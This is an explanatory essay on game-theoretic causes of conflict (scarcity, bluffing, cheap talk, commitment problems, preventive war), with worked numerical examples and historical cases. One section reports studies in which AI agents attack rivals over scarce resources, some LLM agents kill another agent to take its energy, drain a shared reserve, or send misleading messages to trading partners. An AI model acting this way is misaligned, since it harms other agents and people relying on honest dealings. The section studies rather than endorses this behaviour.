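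Acemoglu and colleagues mention the War of the Pacific (1879–1884), in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru over guano deposits that had become valuable for farming. Chile's victory increased its treasury by 900 per cent. They also mention the Chaco War of the 1930s, when Paraguay and Bolivia fought over a region wrongly believed to be rich in oil. Both cases fit the idea that countries fight over what they think a resource is worth. They are weaker evidence that depletion leads to war, because the guano became more valuable through growing use and the Chaco did not have the expected oil to deplete.

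### Artificial agents with too little to share

Researchers can vary scarcity directly in simulations, which they can hardly do with countries. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment in which two computer agents learned by trial and error to play a game called Gathering. An agent earned one point for each apple it collected. It could also fire a beam at the other agent, and two hits removed the target from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earned no points, so the only reason to do it was to collect apples without competition.

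After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples grew back slowly, and also where a hit removed the rival for longer. DeepMind (2017), where the team worked, added that agents capable of more complex strategies fired more often. Scarcity therefore led to aggression without emotion in agents that had learned only to collect rewards. Each agent treated the other as part of its surroundings, and neither could offer a deal, so the experiment does not test whether scarcity can make bargaining fail.

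Newer studies use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side in a simulated world with no food and only enough energy to last a few turns. Each agent could share energy with the other or kill it and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 and two Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

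Masumori and Ikegami see evidence of a survival instinct in these results. But adding a sentence that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7 per cent, which makes it hard to infer a stable drive to survive. The reported rates are also all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials per model. Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones.

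*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of a shared resource that can run out. In its experiment, four copies of the same model shared an energy reserve that partly refilled each round. Each agent represented a household with spare electricity by day and a shortage at night, and was instructed to keep its own supply going. The agents could not communicate, trade or see what the others took. The models tested were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3.

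All three preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet demand and drained it when it could not. In the harshest condition, demand was 1.2 times the reserve's maximum refill rate. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest, which left the same agents with less energy later.

Selfishness alone does not explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The language models behaved more like agents that cared much less about the future. Each may also simply have asked for the energy it needed that night, which would produce early requests close to the observed average of 1.21 times the fastest refill rate.

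There are other reasons to doubt that such agents weigh costs and benefits rationally. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) let groups of six agents pay into a common fund to avert a possible disaster. Four of the five models they tested paid in even when the chance of disaster was zero and paying could only cost them money. Several could correctly identify the choice with the higher expected payoff at a given level of risk, but hardly changed what they paid.

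Scarcity may also affect how honestly agents deal with each other. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that trading agents low on stock had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending a message that a judging model classed as misaligned. With other judging models, the figure fell to between 1.1 and 1.4, an increase that could be due to chance. The researchers also could not tell whether agents were misleading others to get supplies or failing to check their facts.

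### Scarcity without fighting, and fighting amid plenty

People often settle severe shortages peacefully. Hume observes that in some countries water is hard to find and land is abundant, so people own the water and leave the land to everyone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities that sustained shared resources themselves by monitoring use and punishing overuse, with harsher penalties for repeat offenders.

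The threat of a fight can sometimes help protect a resource. Critoph (2019), in *Essays on Conflict Economics*, models two herders who agree to share a pasture but can fight over the gains afterwards. If both are very reluctant to break the peace, they overuse the pasture because neither is much afraid of punishment. If they are too ready to fight, they may underuse it.

Abundant resources do not guarantee peace either. If two people each care only about being richer than the other, doubling both their fortunes makes them no easier to satisfy. Attacking for security, Hobbes's second cause of quarrel, does not depend on a shortage either. Baliga and Sjöström quote the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought that many offensive wars were "unjust precautions" to protect what the attacker already had.

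If scarcity means a shortage of things like food, land or fuel, the claim that scarcity causes conflict can be tested, and it is false as a general rule. Countries with plenty of all three can still go to war, and people who are short of water can agree on who owns the well. Rank and security could also be called scarce, since one side can have more only if the other has less. But on that definition any conflict of interest counts as scarcity, and the claim has very little content.

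## Private information and the incentive to bluff

A shortage can give two agents something to fight over, but if fighting would harm them both, there is usually a deal they would both prefer. They may miss it because one of them does not know what the other would accept. Fearon considers this one of the two main reasons rational leaders go to war. The other is that they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

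### A demand worth the risk

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them, and each has an even chance of winning a war. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by either 0.1 or 0.4, and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

War is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A. It is also worth 0.4 to B if B's cost is low, but only 0.1 if B's cost is high. If A demands 0.6 of the territory, B keeps 0.4 and has no reason to fight in either case. If A demands 0.9, B keeps 0.1. A high-cost B will accept that, but a low-cost B will fight.

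Let h be the probability that B's cost is high. The risky demand is worth 0.9h + 0.4(1 − h) = 0.4 + 0.5h to A, which is more than the 0.6 from the safe demand when h is above 40 per cent. If h is 50 per cent, the risky demand is worth 0.65, so A demands 0.9 and there is an even chance of war.

| Chance that B's cost is high | Value to A of demanding 0.6 | Value to A of demanding 0.9 | Chance of war |
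|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 20% |

A larger demand brings A more if B accepts it but makes B less likely to accept, which political scientists call the risk-return trade-off. War is most likely when A is only just confident enough to gamble. A higher cost of fighting makes A more cautious. If that cost were 0.3 instead of 0.1, A would need to see about a 57 per cent chance that B's cost is high before taking the risk. Fearon proves that if B's cost can lie anywhere in a continuous range and A's own cost is small enough, A will always run some risk of war.

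The war is a costly conflict because it gives each side 0.4, while an even split would give each 0.5. Unlike the crash in Chicken, it can happen without anyone being mistaken, since A can correctly believe that B's cost has a one-half chance of being high. Compared with an even split, A gains 0.05 on average by gambling, and B loses 0.15.

The two sides also agree about who is stronger. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, but Fearon shows that uncertainty about the other side's willingness to fight is enough.

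### Why B's word is not enough

A learns nothing by asking B about its costs. A high-cost B gets 0.1 if A knows the truth and 0.4 if A believes its cost is low, so it will say that its cost is low. A low-cost B will say the same. B's answer is cheap talk, meaning a statement that costs nothing to make and binds nobody.

Fearon proves that B's statements don't change the risk of war, for any finite number of types of B and a large set of possible statements. Suppose that one statement led A to demand 0.6 and another led A to demand 0.9. Any B willing to accept 0.9 would do better to make the first statement, so only a B that intended to fight would make the second. But A would never respond with a demand that was sure to start a war, because it can always get 0.5 peacefully by demanding no more than its chance of winning. A therefore makes the same demand whatever B says. The proof leaves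 out cases where A chooses between demands at random.

Cheap talk can help in other settings. Agents who deal with each other repeatedly may tell the truth to protect their reputations. Economists have also described negotiations in which one side uses cheap talk to show that it is serious about reaching a deal.

Agents may also have reason to seem weaker or less determined than they are. A state that reveals its strength may lose the advantage of surprise, and one that admits it is ready to fight may look like the aggressor.

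### Signals that cost something

B can try to support its claim by doing something a bluffer would avoid. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country and making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon.

B may not be able to prove that its cost of fighting is low by spending money. In the example, a low-cost B would pay nothing to be believed, since it gets 0.4 whether it fights or accepts A's safe demand, while a high-cost B would pay up to 0.3 to pass as low-cost.

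A risk of war can better separate a low-cost B from a high-cost B, because war is worse for the high-cost B. Suppose the two sides settle in the middle of the bargaining range once A knows B's cost. A low-cost B then gets 0.5 and a high-cost B gets 0.35. Before they negotiate, B can mobilise its army, which starts a war with probability r. A high-cost B that mobilises to pass as low-cost can expect 0.5(1 − r) + 0.1r. This falls to 0.35 when r reaches 0.375, so mobilising is convincing only if it brings at least a 37.5 per cent chance of war. A low-cost B will still mobilise at that risk, because it can expect about 0.46, compared with the 0.4 it would get by fighting if A mistook it for a high-cost B.

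A learns B's type from the signal, but the signal can also start the war that both wanted to avoid. If A had agreed to an even split with either type, there would have been no risk of war. Fearon concludes that costly signals do not generally remove this risk and may increase it.

Public promises can also lead to war even when they reveal private information. *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2008) studies a leader who publicly promises to win a certain share of a divisible prize and would be punished politically for accepting less. In the original example, where A makes a single demand, suppose that a low-cost B promises its citizens at least 0.5. If that persuades A to give B 0.5, a high-cost B will make the same promise. To show that its cost is low, a low-cost B has to promise more than 0.6. But A can get 0.4 by fighting, so it will not give B more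 than 0.6, and they go to war even though A now knows B's cost.

A moderate promise can prevent war without revealing B's type. Suppose both types of B promise to accept no less than 0.3, and breaking the promise would be very costly. A high-cost B will no longer accept 0.1, so A's risky demand cannot exceed 0.7. If the two types are equally likely, that demand is worth 0.55 to A, less than the 0.6 it gets from the safe demand. A therefore makes the safe demand and avoids war.

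A war can itself be a signal to others. Fearon mentions that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to preserve a reputation for being willing to fight. A small country may also fight a war it expects to lose, as Finland did against the Soviet Union, to show that it will be hard to subdue.

### July 1914 and the Russo-Japanese War

Fearon's first historical case is the crisis that led to the First World War. In July 1914, German leaders secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 18 July, the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that his government would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, because Russia had reason to give such a warning whether or not it would fight.

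Germany also had reason to hide how strongly it supported Austria. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg feared that revealing this would make Germany look like the aggressor, which could cost him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against Germany. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, and he pretended to go along with a British proposal for a peace conference. Fearon suggests that this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

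The second case, the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, arose from a disagreement about the two sides' relative strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to well over 100 percent. During 1903, Japan repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions because it expected Japan to settle for less.

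Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew more than Russia did about the recently reformed Japanese army. But it could not use this knowledge to get a better deal. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made victory less likely. Most historians who have studied the case closely think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had too.

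The 1914 case fits the bluffing model well. German leaders dismissed a warning because a bluffer would have given it too. The 1904 case is less clear. If Russian leaders had been reasoning carefully, they should have wondered what a weaker country knew that made it willing to risk war. Fearon admits that he knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances of winning because the other side refused to back down. He suggests that limits on people's ability to reason may explain more disagreements about strength than private information does. Overconfidence can also have emotional sources.

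### Whether both sides can expect to win

Harsanyi's argument that rational agents with the same information must agree relies on a common prior, meaning that the agents all assign the same probabilities to every possibility before learning anything in private. Any disagreement must then come from what they have learned since.

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational agents with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both agents know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

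To see why, suppose it were common knowledge that A puts A's chance of victory at 70 per cent and B puts it at 50 per cent. In every situation consistent with what is common knowledge, A's private information would lead A to an estimate of 70 per cent, so A's average over all these situations would also be 70 per cent. By the same reasoning, B's average would be 50 per cent. But if A and B started with the same probabilities, their averages over the same situations must be equal, so these two estimates cannot both be common knowledge.

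Aumann's theorem allows Russia and Japan to hold conflicting estimates as long as each is unsure what the other thinks. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that the disagreement should end once both sides are openly ready to fight. They illustrate this with a bet in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each player pays a small fee.

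Alice might start by planning to play if she rolls a 4, 5 or 6. Bob will reason the same way, so if he agrees to play, he has at least a 4. Alice then cannot win with a 4, so she should play only with a 5 or 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 cannot win either. If both will play only with a 6, they can only tie and lose the fee, so neither ever plays.

Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for war. They assume that war happens only if both countries choose to fight, that either can choose a settlement instead, and that the terms do not depend on which one does. If both are willing to fight, each should conclude that it has overrated its own strength or underrated its opponent's. No equilibrium of such a game includes a war. The result holds even for leaders who ignore some bad news, though it can fail if the two sides start with different priors.

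Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that an international crisis is not like a bet. Alice can refuse to bet without paying Bob anything, but a country that wants to avoid war usually has to offer its opponent something at least as good as fighting. In Fey and Ramsay's model, it can avoid war without making such an offer. Suppose war is worth 0.25 to each country, and the settlement gives one of them 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second country would rather fight, but the first can prevent the war simply by choosing to negotiate.

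Agreeing to play the dice game is also a sign of strength, because nobody with a low number would want to play. A threat of war in a crisis is a much weaker sign, because a weak country may make one in the hope of a concession.

Slantchev and Tarar argue that the risk-return trade-off is a form of mutual optimism. If A does not know how strong B is, war occurs when A is fairly confident that B is weak but B is strong. Fey and Ramsay do not count this as mutual optimism because, once B refuses A's demand, A knows that B is strong. A would then like to make B a better offer, but the model's rules do not allow it. Fey and Ramsay argue that one country would call the other at this point if they had a hotline.

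Slantchev and Tarar answer that A may stay optimistic after a refusal. Suppose B is equally likely to have a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of winning, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A's best first offer is 0.15, which only the weakest B accepts. If B refuses and A can make one final offer, A's best choice is 0.4, which the strongest B will still refuse. They also answer that if A can always prevent war by making another offer, B's threat to fight is empty and A never has to concede anything.

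Both pairs of authors accept that private information can lead to war. They disagree mainly about whether a crisis can reach a point after which no offer will stop the fighting. Some crises probably do, since a country that wants to attack does not need its opponent's permission. Fey and Ramsay's theorem is still a good reason to doubt accounts in which two rational governments openly expect to gain from the same war and either could easily call it off.

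### What a better negotiation could achieve

A's single demand is a crude way to bargain. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) ask whether any procedure could overcome the problem of private information. They consider a buyer and a seller of one object, each of whom knows only their own value for it. The two values are independent and could fall anywhere in overlapping ranges.

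Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises the deal. This holds if both act in their own interest and can walk away. The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and every other form of bargaining, because a mediator who asked both people for their true values could reproduce the outcome of any of them.

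Suppose the buyer's and seller's values for an object are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Each writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at $40 asks for about $52 and a buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48, so they miss a sale that would have produced a gain of $20. When values are distributed this way, no procedure produces a larger average gain, yet a sale takes place only if the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales fail, although they account for only about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

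In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa (2026) notes that the theorem applies when the gains from trade are uncertain. War is different because both sides know they would do better to avoid it. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, van Damme and Lang (2024) study bargaining where both sides know that failing to agree is wasteful. They find that deals that always prevent a breakdown often exist, but when the two sides divide a fixed total, the terms of such deals cannot depend on what each side privately knows about its alternative to a deal.

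In the original example, an even split gives both types of B more than they could get by fighting, and gives A more than the 0.4 it could get that way. But A can expect more from the risky demand than from the split. A would accept the split if a mediator proposed it and A had no chance to demand anything else.

In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay consider uncertainty about the costs of fighting relatively benign, but find that uncertainty about strength makes peace much harder to guarantee. They show that when strength is uncertain, under fairly weak conditions, no bargaining game with voluntary agreements can completely remove the risk of war.

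Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, B is equally likely to have an 80 or a 20 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A strong B will not accept less than 0.7. A weak B can claim to be strong, so any arrangement that always keeps the peace must give it at least 0.7 too, which leaves A with at most 0.3. But war is worth 0.1 to A against a strong B and 0.7 against a weak one, an average of 0.4, so A would rather fight than agree to any arrangement that is certain to prevent war.

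### How fighting reveals information

A weak army can claim to be strong, but it is more likely than a strong one to collapse in battle. Suppose A initially thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B is weak. A weak B has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing in any month of fighting, and a strong B has a 5 per cent chance. If B is still fighting after six months, the probability that it is weak has fallen to about 59 per cent, and after a year it is about 34 per cent. A's prospects look worse the longer B survives, so A becomes willing to offer more. Eventually A may offer enough for even a strong B to accept, which would end the war.

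If the two sides kept negotiating, A could learn very quickly whether B was strong. When B refused a low offer, A would see that B was probably strong and immediately make a better offer. But a weak B would expect this and refuse the low offer too, so A might as well make the better offer at the start. Economists call a similar argument about buyers and sellers the Coase conjecture.

In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) show that the argument fails if A would rather fight to the end than begin with an offer generous enough for a strong B. If A made that offer after only a brief fight, a weak B would hold out for it. A therefore waits to make it until the fighting has removed most of what a weak B could gain by bluffing. As a result, the war has a minimum expected length, even if A and B can exchange offers at any moment.

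In Baliga and Sjöström's model, outside help for B can prolong the war by making it harder for A to settle. They recommend intervening only if the help is large enough to make weak and strong versions of B nearly alike, so that A no longer gains by trying to tell them apart. They assume that any peace agreement is binding, so A never has to worry that B will accept an offer and later attack.

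## Agreements that cannot be enforced

Two sides that know everything about each other can still go to war if one of them would later gain by breaking their agreement and nobody could stop it. Better information does not help, because each side already knows that the other will have a reason to cheat. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest form of this problem.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose A and B have promised each other not to arm. Cooperating means keeping the promise, and defecting means breaking it. The first number in each cell is A's utility and the second is B's.

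| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the promise, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by not arming. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by not arming. Arming is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant choice. B is in the same position, so both arm and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping their word.

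A driver in Chicken would swerve if she knew the other would drive straight on. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing what the other player will do makes no difference, because defecting is the best reply to either choice. A more solemn promise makes no difference either, unless it changes the payoffs. If guilt about cheating made the 5 worth only 2 to a player, she would cooperate with a partner who cooperated, but the two would then be playing a different game.

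Many agents can face the same incentives when they share a resource. Suppose ten herders use one pasture, and each can add a cow. The cow earns its owner $10 a year, but it eats grass that the other animals need, which costs each of the ten herders $2. The owner gains $8 whatever the others do, so all ten add a cow. Each then earns $10 and loses $20, a net loss of $10. Every herder can foresee this loss, but none of them would gain by being the only one not to add a cow.

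### When repetition helps

Players who expect to meet again can punish a broken promise. Suppose A and B play the game every year with no fixed end, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Let d be the discount factor, the weight each gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today. A low d can reflect impatience or a high chance that the game will end before next year.

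Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d). Defecting brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, for a total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which simplifies to d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If d is 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. If d is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7.

Milder punishments work only on more patient players. Under tit-for-tat, each player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Someone who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 this year (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 the next (0 instead of 3), so tit-for-tat deters this only if d is at least two thirds. Under the harsher rule, however, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good.

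The ten herders could protect their pasture in the same way, by agreeing that if anyone adds a cow, everyone will. A herder who cheats then gains $8 in the first year and loses $10 in every later year, so cheating is a bad choice for anyone who values next year's money at 44 per cent or more of this year's. If the others take three years to notice the extra cow, that figure rises to 76 per cent.

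Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If A and B each expect the other to defect every year, neither can do better than to defect every year as well.

Cooperation also breaks down if both players know which round will be the last. Suppose they will play exactly ten times. Nobody can punish a defection in the tenth round, so both defect in it. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each ends up with 10 in total instead of 30. The argument requires each player to be sure that the other will reason this way at every step.

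### Striking first

Repetition does not help either when a betrayal eliminates the victim. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace, and the victim of a betrayal cannot retaliate. Suppose that living side by side is worth 3 a year to each of them, and living without the rival is worth 5. With a discount factor d of 0.9, peace is worth 30 in total and murder 50. With a d of 0.99, peace is worth 300 and murder 500, so greater patience does not make peace more attractive than murder.

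States would be in a similar position if attacking first greatly improved their chances of winning. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and each loses 0.15 by fighting, whoever wins. If they attack simultaneously, each has an even chance of winning. If only one attacks, it wins with a probability of 0.7. The table shows their choices when they have agreed to split the territory evenly.

| | B waits | B attacks |
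|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.15, 0.55 |
| **A attacks** | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other waits or attacks, so they fight and get 0.35 each. Agents who attack only out of fear differ because they would wait if they were sure the other side would too.

No other split would keep the peace. Each side can get 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 by attacking first, so A will wait only if its share is at least 0.55, and B will wait only if A's share is 0.45 or less. In general, no peaceful split is self-enforcing when the gap between the chances of winning by striking first and by striking second is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Here the gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the combined cost is 0.3. Powell stresses that bargains still exist in such a case. Both sides would prefer any split that gave each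 of them more than 0.35 to the war they end up fighting, but neither can commit to waiting.

The claim that a new weapon favours attack can mean different things, and Fearon shows that the difference matters. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the bargaining range narrows but never closes. If the weapon makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, war becomes more frightening to a state that cares most about survival, and the range may widen.

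Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every peaceful split. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. They began to worry about being struck first only late in the crisis, and they also saw serious political disadvantages in attacking first. Smaller advantages can still make other problems worse, because they leave fewer splits that both sides would accept, and a bluff or a misjudged demand is then more likely to start a war. If the chances in the example were 0.6 and 0.4, A's share would have to lie between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 0.35 to 0.65 without any first-strike advantage.

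### Fighting a rival before it grows stronger

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from gaining strength. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. The usual explanation is that the declining state expects its rival to attack later and prefers to fight while it is still strong. But the rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it ought to offer the declining state enough to keep the peace.

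Fearon uses a model with many periods to show why such an offer can fail. Suppose a territory yields 1 a year. Each year A demands a share of it, and B either accepts or fights. They can fight only once, and the winner keeps the territory forever. A's chance of winning is p1 in the first year and a higher p2 in every later year. War reduces B's payoff once, by cB, and both sides discount the future by d.

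If B fights in the first year, it can expect (1 − p1)/(1 − d) − cB. With d at 0.9, p1 at 0.3 and cB at 1, that is 0.7/0.1 − 1 = 6.

If B waits, A will be stronger from the second year on and will demand as much as B can bear. B's prospects in a war will then have fallen to (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − cB, so A will leave B an income worth exactly that much. This means that A takes p2 + cB(1 − d) of the territory every year. The most that A can offer in return for peace is the whole territory in the first year, which is worth 1 to B. B therefore attacks if

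(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − cB > 1 + d × [(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − cB].

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and cancelling terms leaves

d × p2 − p1 > cB × (1 − d)².

The table applies this to the same numbers. War is worth 6 to B in every row.

| A's chance of winning from year 2 | B's share from year 2 | Most that peace can be worth to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.58 | 6.22 | Peace |
| 34% | 0.56 | 6.04 | Peace |
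| 50% | 0.40 | 4.60 | War |
| 80% | 0.10 | 1.90 | War |

A permanent deal could make both sides better off even in the last row. If B kept 65 per cent of the territory forever, its income would be worth 6.5. A's would be worth 3.5, compared with 2 from war if war also costs A 1. But B attacks in the first year because it knows that in the second year A could demand 90 per cent instead of 35, and B would have to accept.

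Whether the change leads to war depends more on its speed than on its size. A's chance of winning can rise from 30 to 80 per cent without a war if the rise takes at least eight yearly steps and the early steps are small. Each year A can give up enough of the territory to make waiting worthwhile for B, and B knows it will still be fairly strong the following year.

In this model B fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, not an attack by A. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it could have used its control of oil to drive up prices, though it would not have invaded the United States. Both sides know that A would like to avoid a war and that it will use its strength once it has it, so B's mistrust doesn't come from uncertainty about A's character.

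B also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting in the second year rather than accepting A's larger demand, A would gain no leverage by growing stronger, and B would have no reason to attack in the first year.

A might avoid the war by staying weaker. If it could limit its chance of winning to 34 per cent, peace would be worth 4 to it in total, twice what it could expect if B attacked. Fearon suggests that the European powers did something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too.

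Fear of a rising rival contributed to the First World War. German leaders worried that Russia's growing military power would let it act more aggressively in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and a weaker Austria would have had to accept the more aggressive policy. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. But the fear made them more willing to risk Russia fighting, a risk they had also misjudged because they lacked information.

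### A power shift in the laboratory

In historical cases, a commitment problem can rarely be separated from private information, but an experimenter can add or remove either one. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, had volunteers play the leaders of two countries bargaining over a prize. According to the paper's supplement, the prize was worth 10 points, at 50 cents per point. Each one-hour session had 17 rounds, and the computer picked nine of them at random for payment. Players changed opponents after every round and never met the same one twice within a scenario, so they could not build trust through repeated play.

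Each round had two stages. In the first, country A proposed a split, and country B could agree or go to war. A war in this stage gave each side 5 points minus its cost of fighting. If B agreed, A became stronger, so a war in the second stage would give A 7 points and B 3, minus the same costs. In that stage A made its final demand, and B could again agree or fight. In some rounds the computer held A to its first proposal, and in others A could change it.

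When war took 2 points from each country, fighting in the first stage left each with 3. If the computer enforced the first proposal, a rational A would demand 7 points and B would accept 3. Without enforcement, A would raise its demand to 9 in the second stage, because B could then get only 1 point by fighting. A rational B would foresee this and go to war at once, whatever A had proposed. Quek's model therefore predicts no wars with enforcement and certain war without it.

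Quek found that players fought much more often when agreements could not be enforced. Some players knew their own cost of fighting but were told only that their opponent's could be anything from 0 to 4 points. When power was shifting, this private information did not significantly change how often players fought. That fits the model, which predicts war without enforcement whether or not the players know each other's costs.

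The players were people, so calculation may not account for all of the extra fighting. Someone who watched A go back on its proposal could fight out of resentment, even when accepting would have paid just as well. The stakes were also only a few dollars. Quek partly addresses the low stakes with a case study of Japan's decisions before the Pacific War, and argues in the supplement that people whose lives are at risk would probably be less trusting, in which case the experiment understates the effect.

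### Land that makes its owner stronger

In Fearon's model of preventive war, one state grows stronger for reasons unrelated to the bargaining. But sometimes a concession itself changes the balance of power. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to make a credible promise not to do so may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid, although bluffing also hampered the talks.

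Powell describes Fearon's later finding that giving up land that strengthens a rival need not lead to war. If each small piece of land changes A's chance of winning only slightly, A can keep demanding pieces just small enough that B never does better by fighting. B gives up land piece by piece, and the two sides stay at peace.

The result changes if one piece of land brings a sudden jump in strength, as a mountain pass or the Golan Heights might. B may give up all the land up to the pass but fight for the pass itself. In Fearon's version, even a small jump can cause war if both sides are very patient, because the losses from war occur once while the territory yields benefits forever. Powell finds it more natural to assume that war also destroys a share of those benefits in every later year. Then only a large jump causes war. If fighting destroyed 20 per cent of the territory's value, the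 pass would have to raise A's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

### What these wars have in common

Powell argues that pre-emptive wars, preventive wars and wars over strategic land all arise from large, rapid shifts in power. In each case, two sides are dividing benefits that arrive over time, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can secure a share by force, but fighting destroys some of the benefits, and the share each could secure changes over time. The side that is stronger today will accept peace only if the other promises it enough of the future benefits. If the weaker side is about to become much stronger, it can't credibly promise that much.

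Pre-emption fits this description because the decision to negotiate itself shifts power. In the example of the even split, A has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it attacks now. If it negotiates instead, B can strike first, and A's chance of winning can fall to 30 per cent.

Under Powell's condition, peace fails if what the rising side could get by fighting grows from one period to the next, after discounting, by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the benefits once each side has as much as it could get by fighting. In the preventive war example, the territory is worth 10 in total, and war is worth 6 to B and 2 to A, so the surplus is 2. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, A can get 7 by force. That is worth 6.3 a year earlier, a gain of 4.3, which is larger than the surplus, so the two sides fight.

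The test is stricter than Fearon's because it allows the declining side the whole surplus in later years. Peace survives only until A's chance of winning reaches about 34 per cent when A makes the demands after the first year, but would survive until about 54 per cent if B made them. Whether a moderate shift causes a war therefore depends on which side is better placed to bargain, while a large shift causes one in either case.

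When the sides are very patient, Powell's condition reduces to a single threshold, which depends on the share of the value that war destroys. The threshold applies to a rival's growth, the jump in strength from gaining a piece of land, and the advantage of striking first rather than second.

| Share of the value that war destroys | Shift in the chance of winning above which peace fails |
|---|---|
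| 10% | 11 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 33% | 50 percentage points |
| 50% or more | No shift is large enough |

Sufficiently destructive weapons should therefore prevent wars of this kind between rational states, provided that the attacker cannot escape the destruction.

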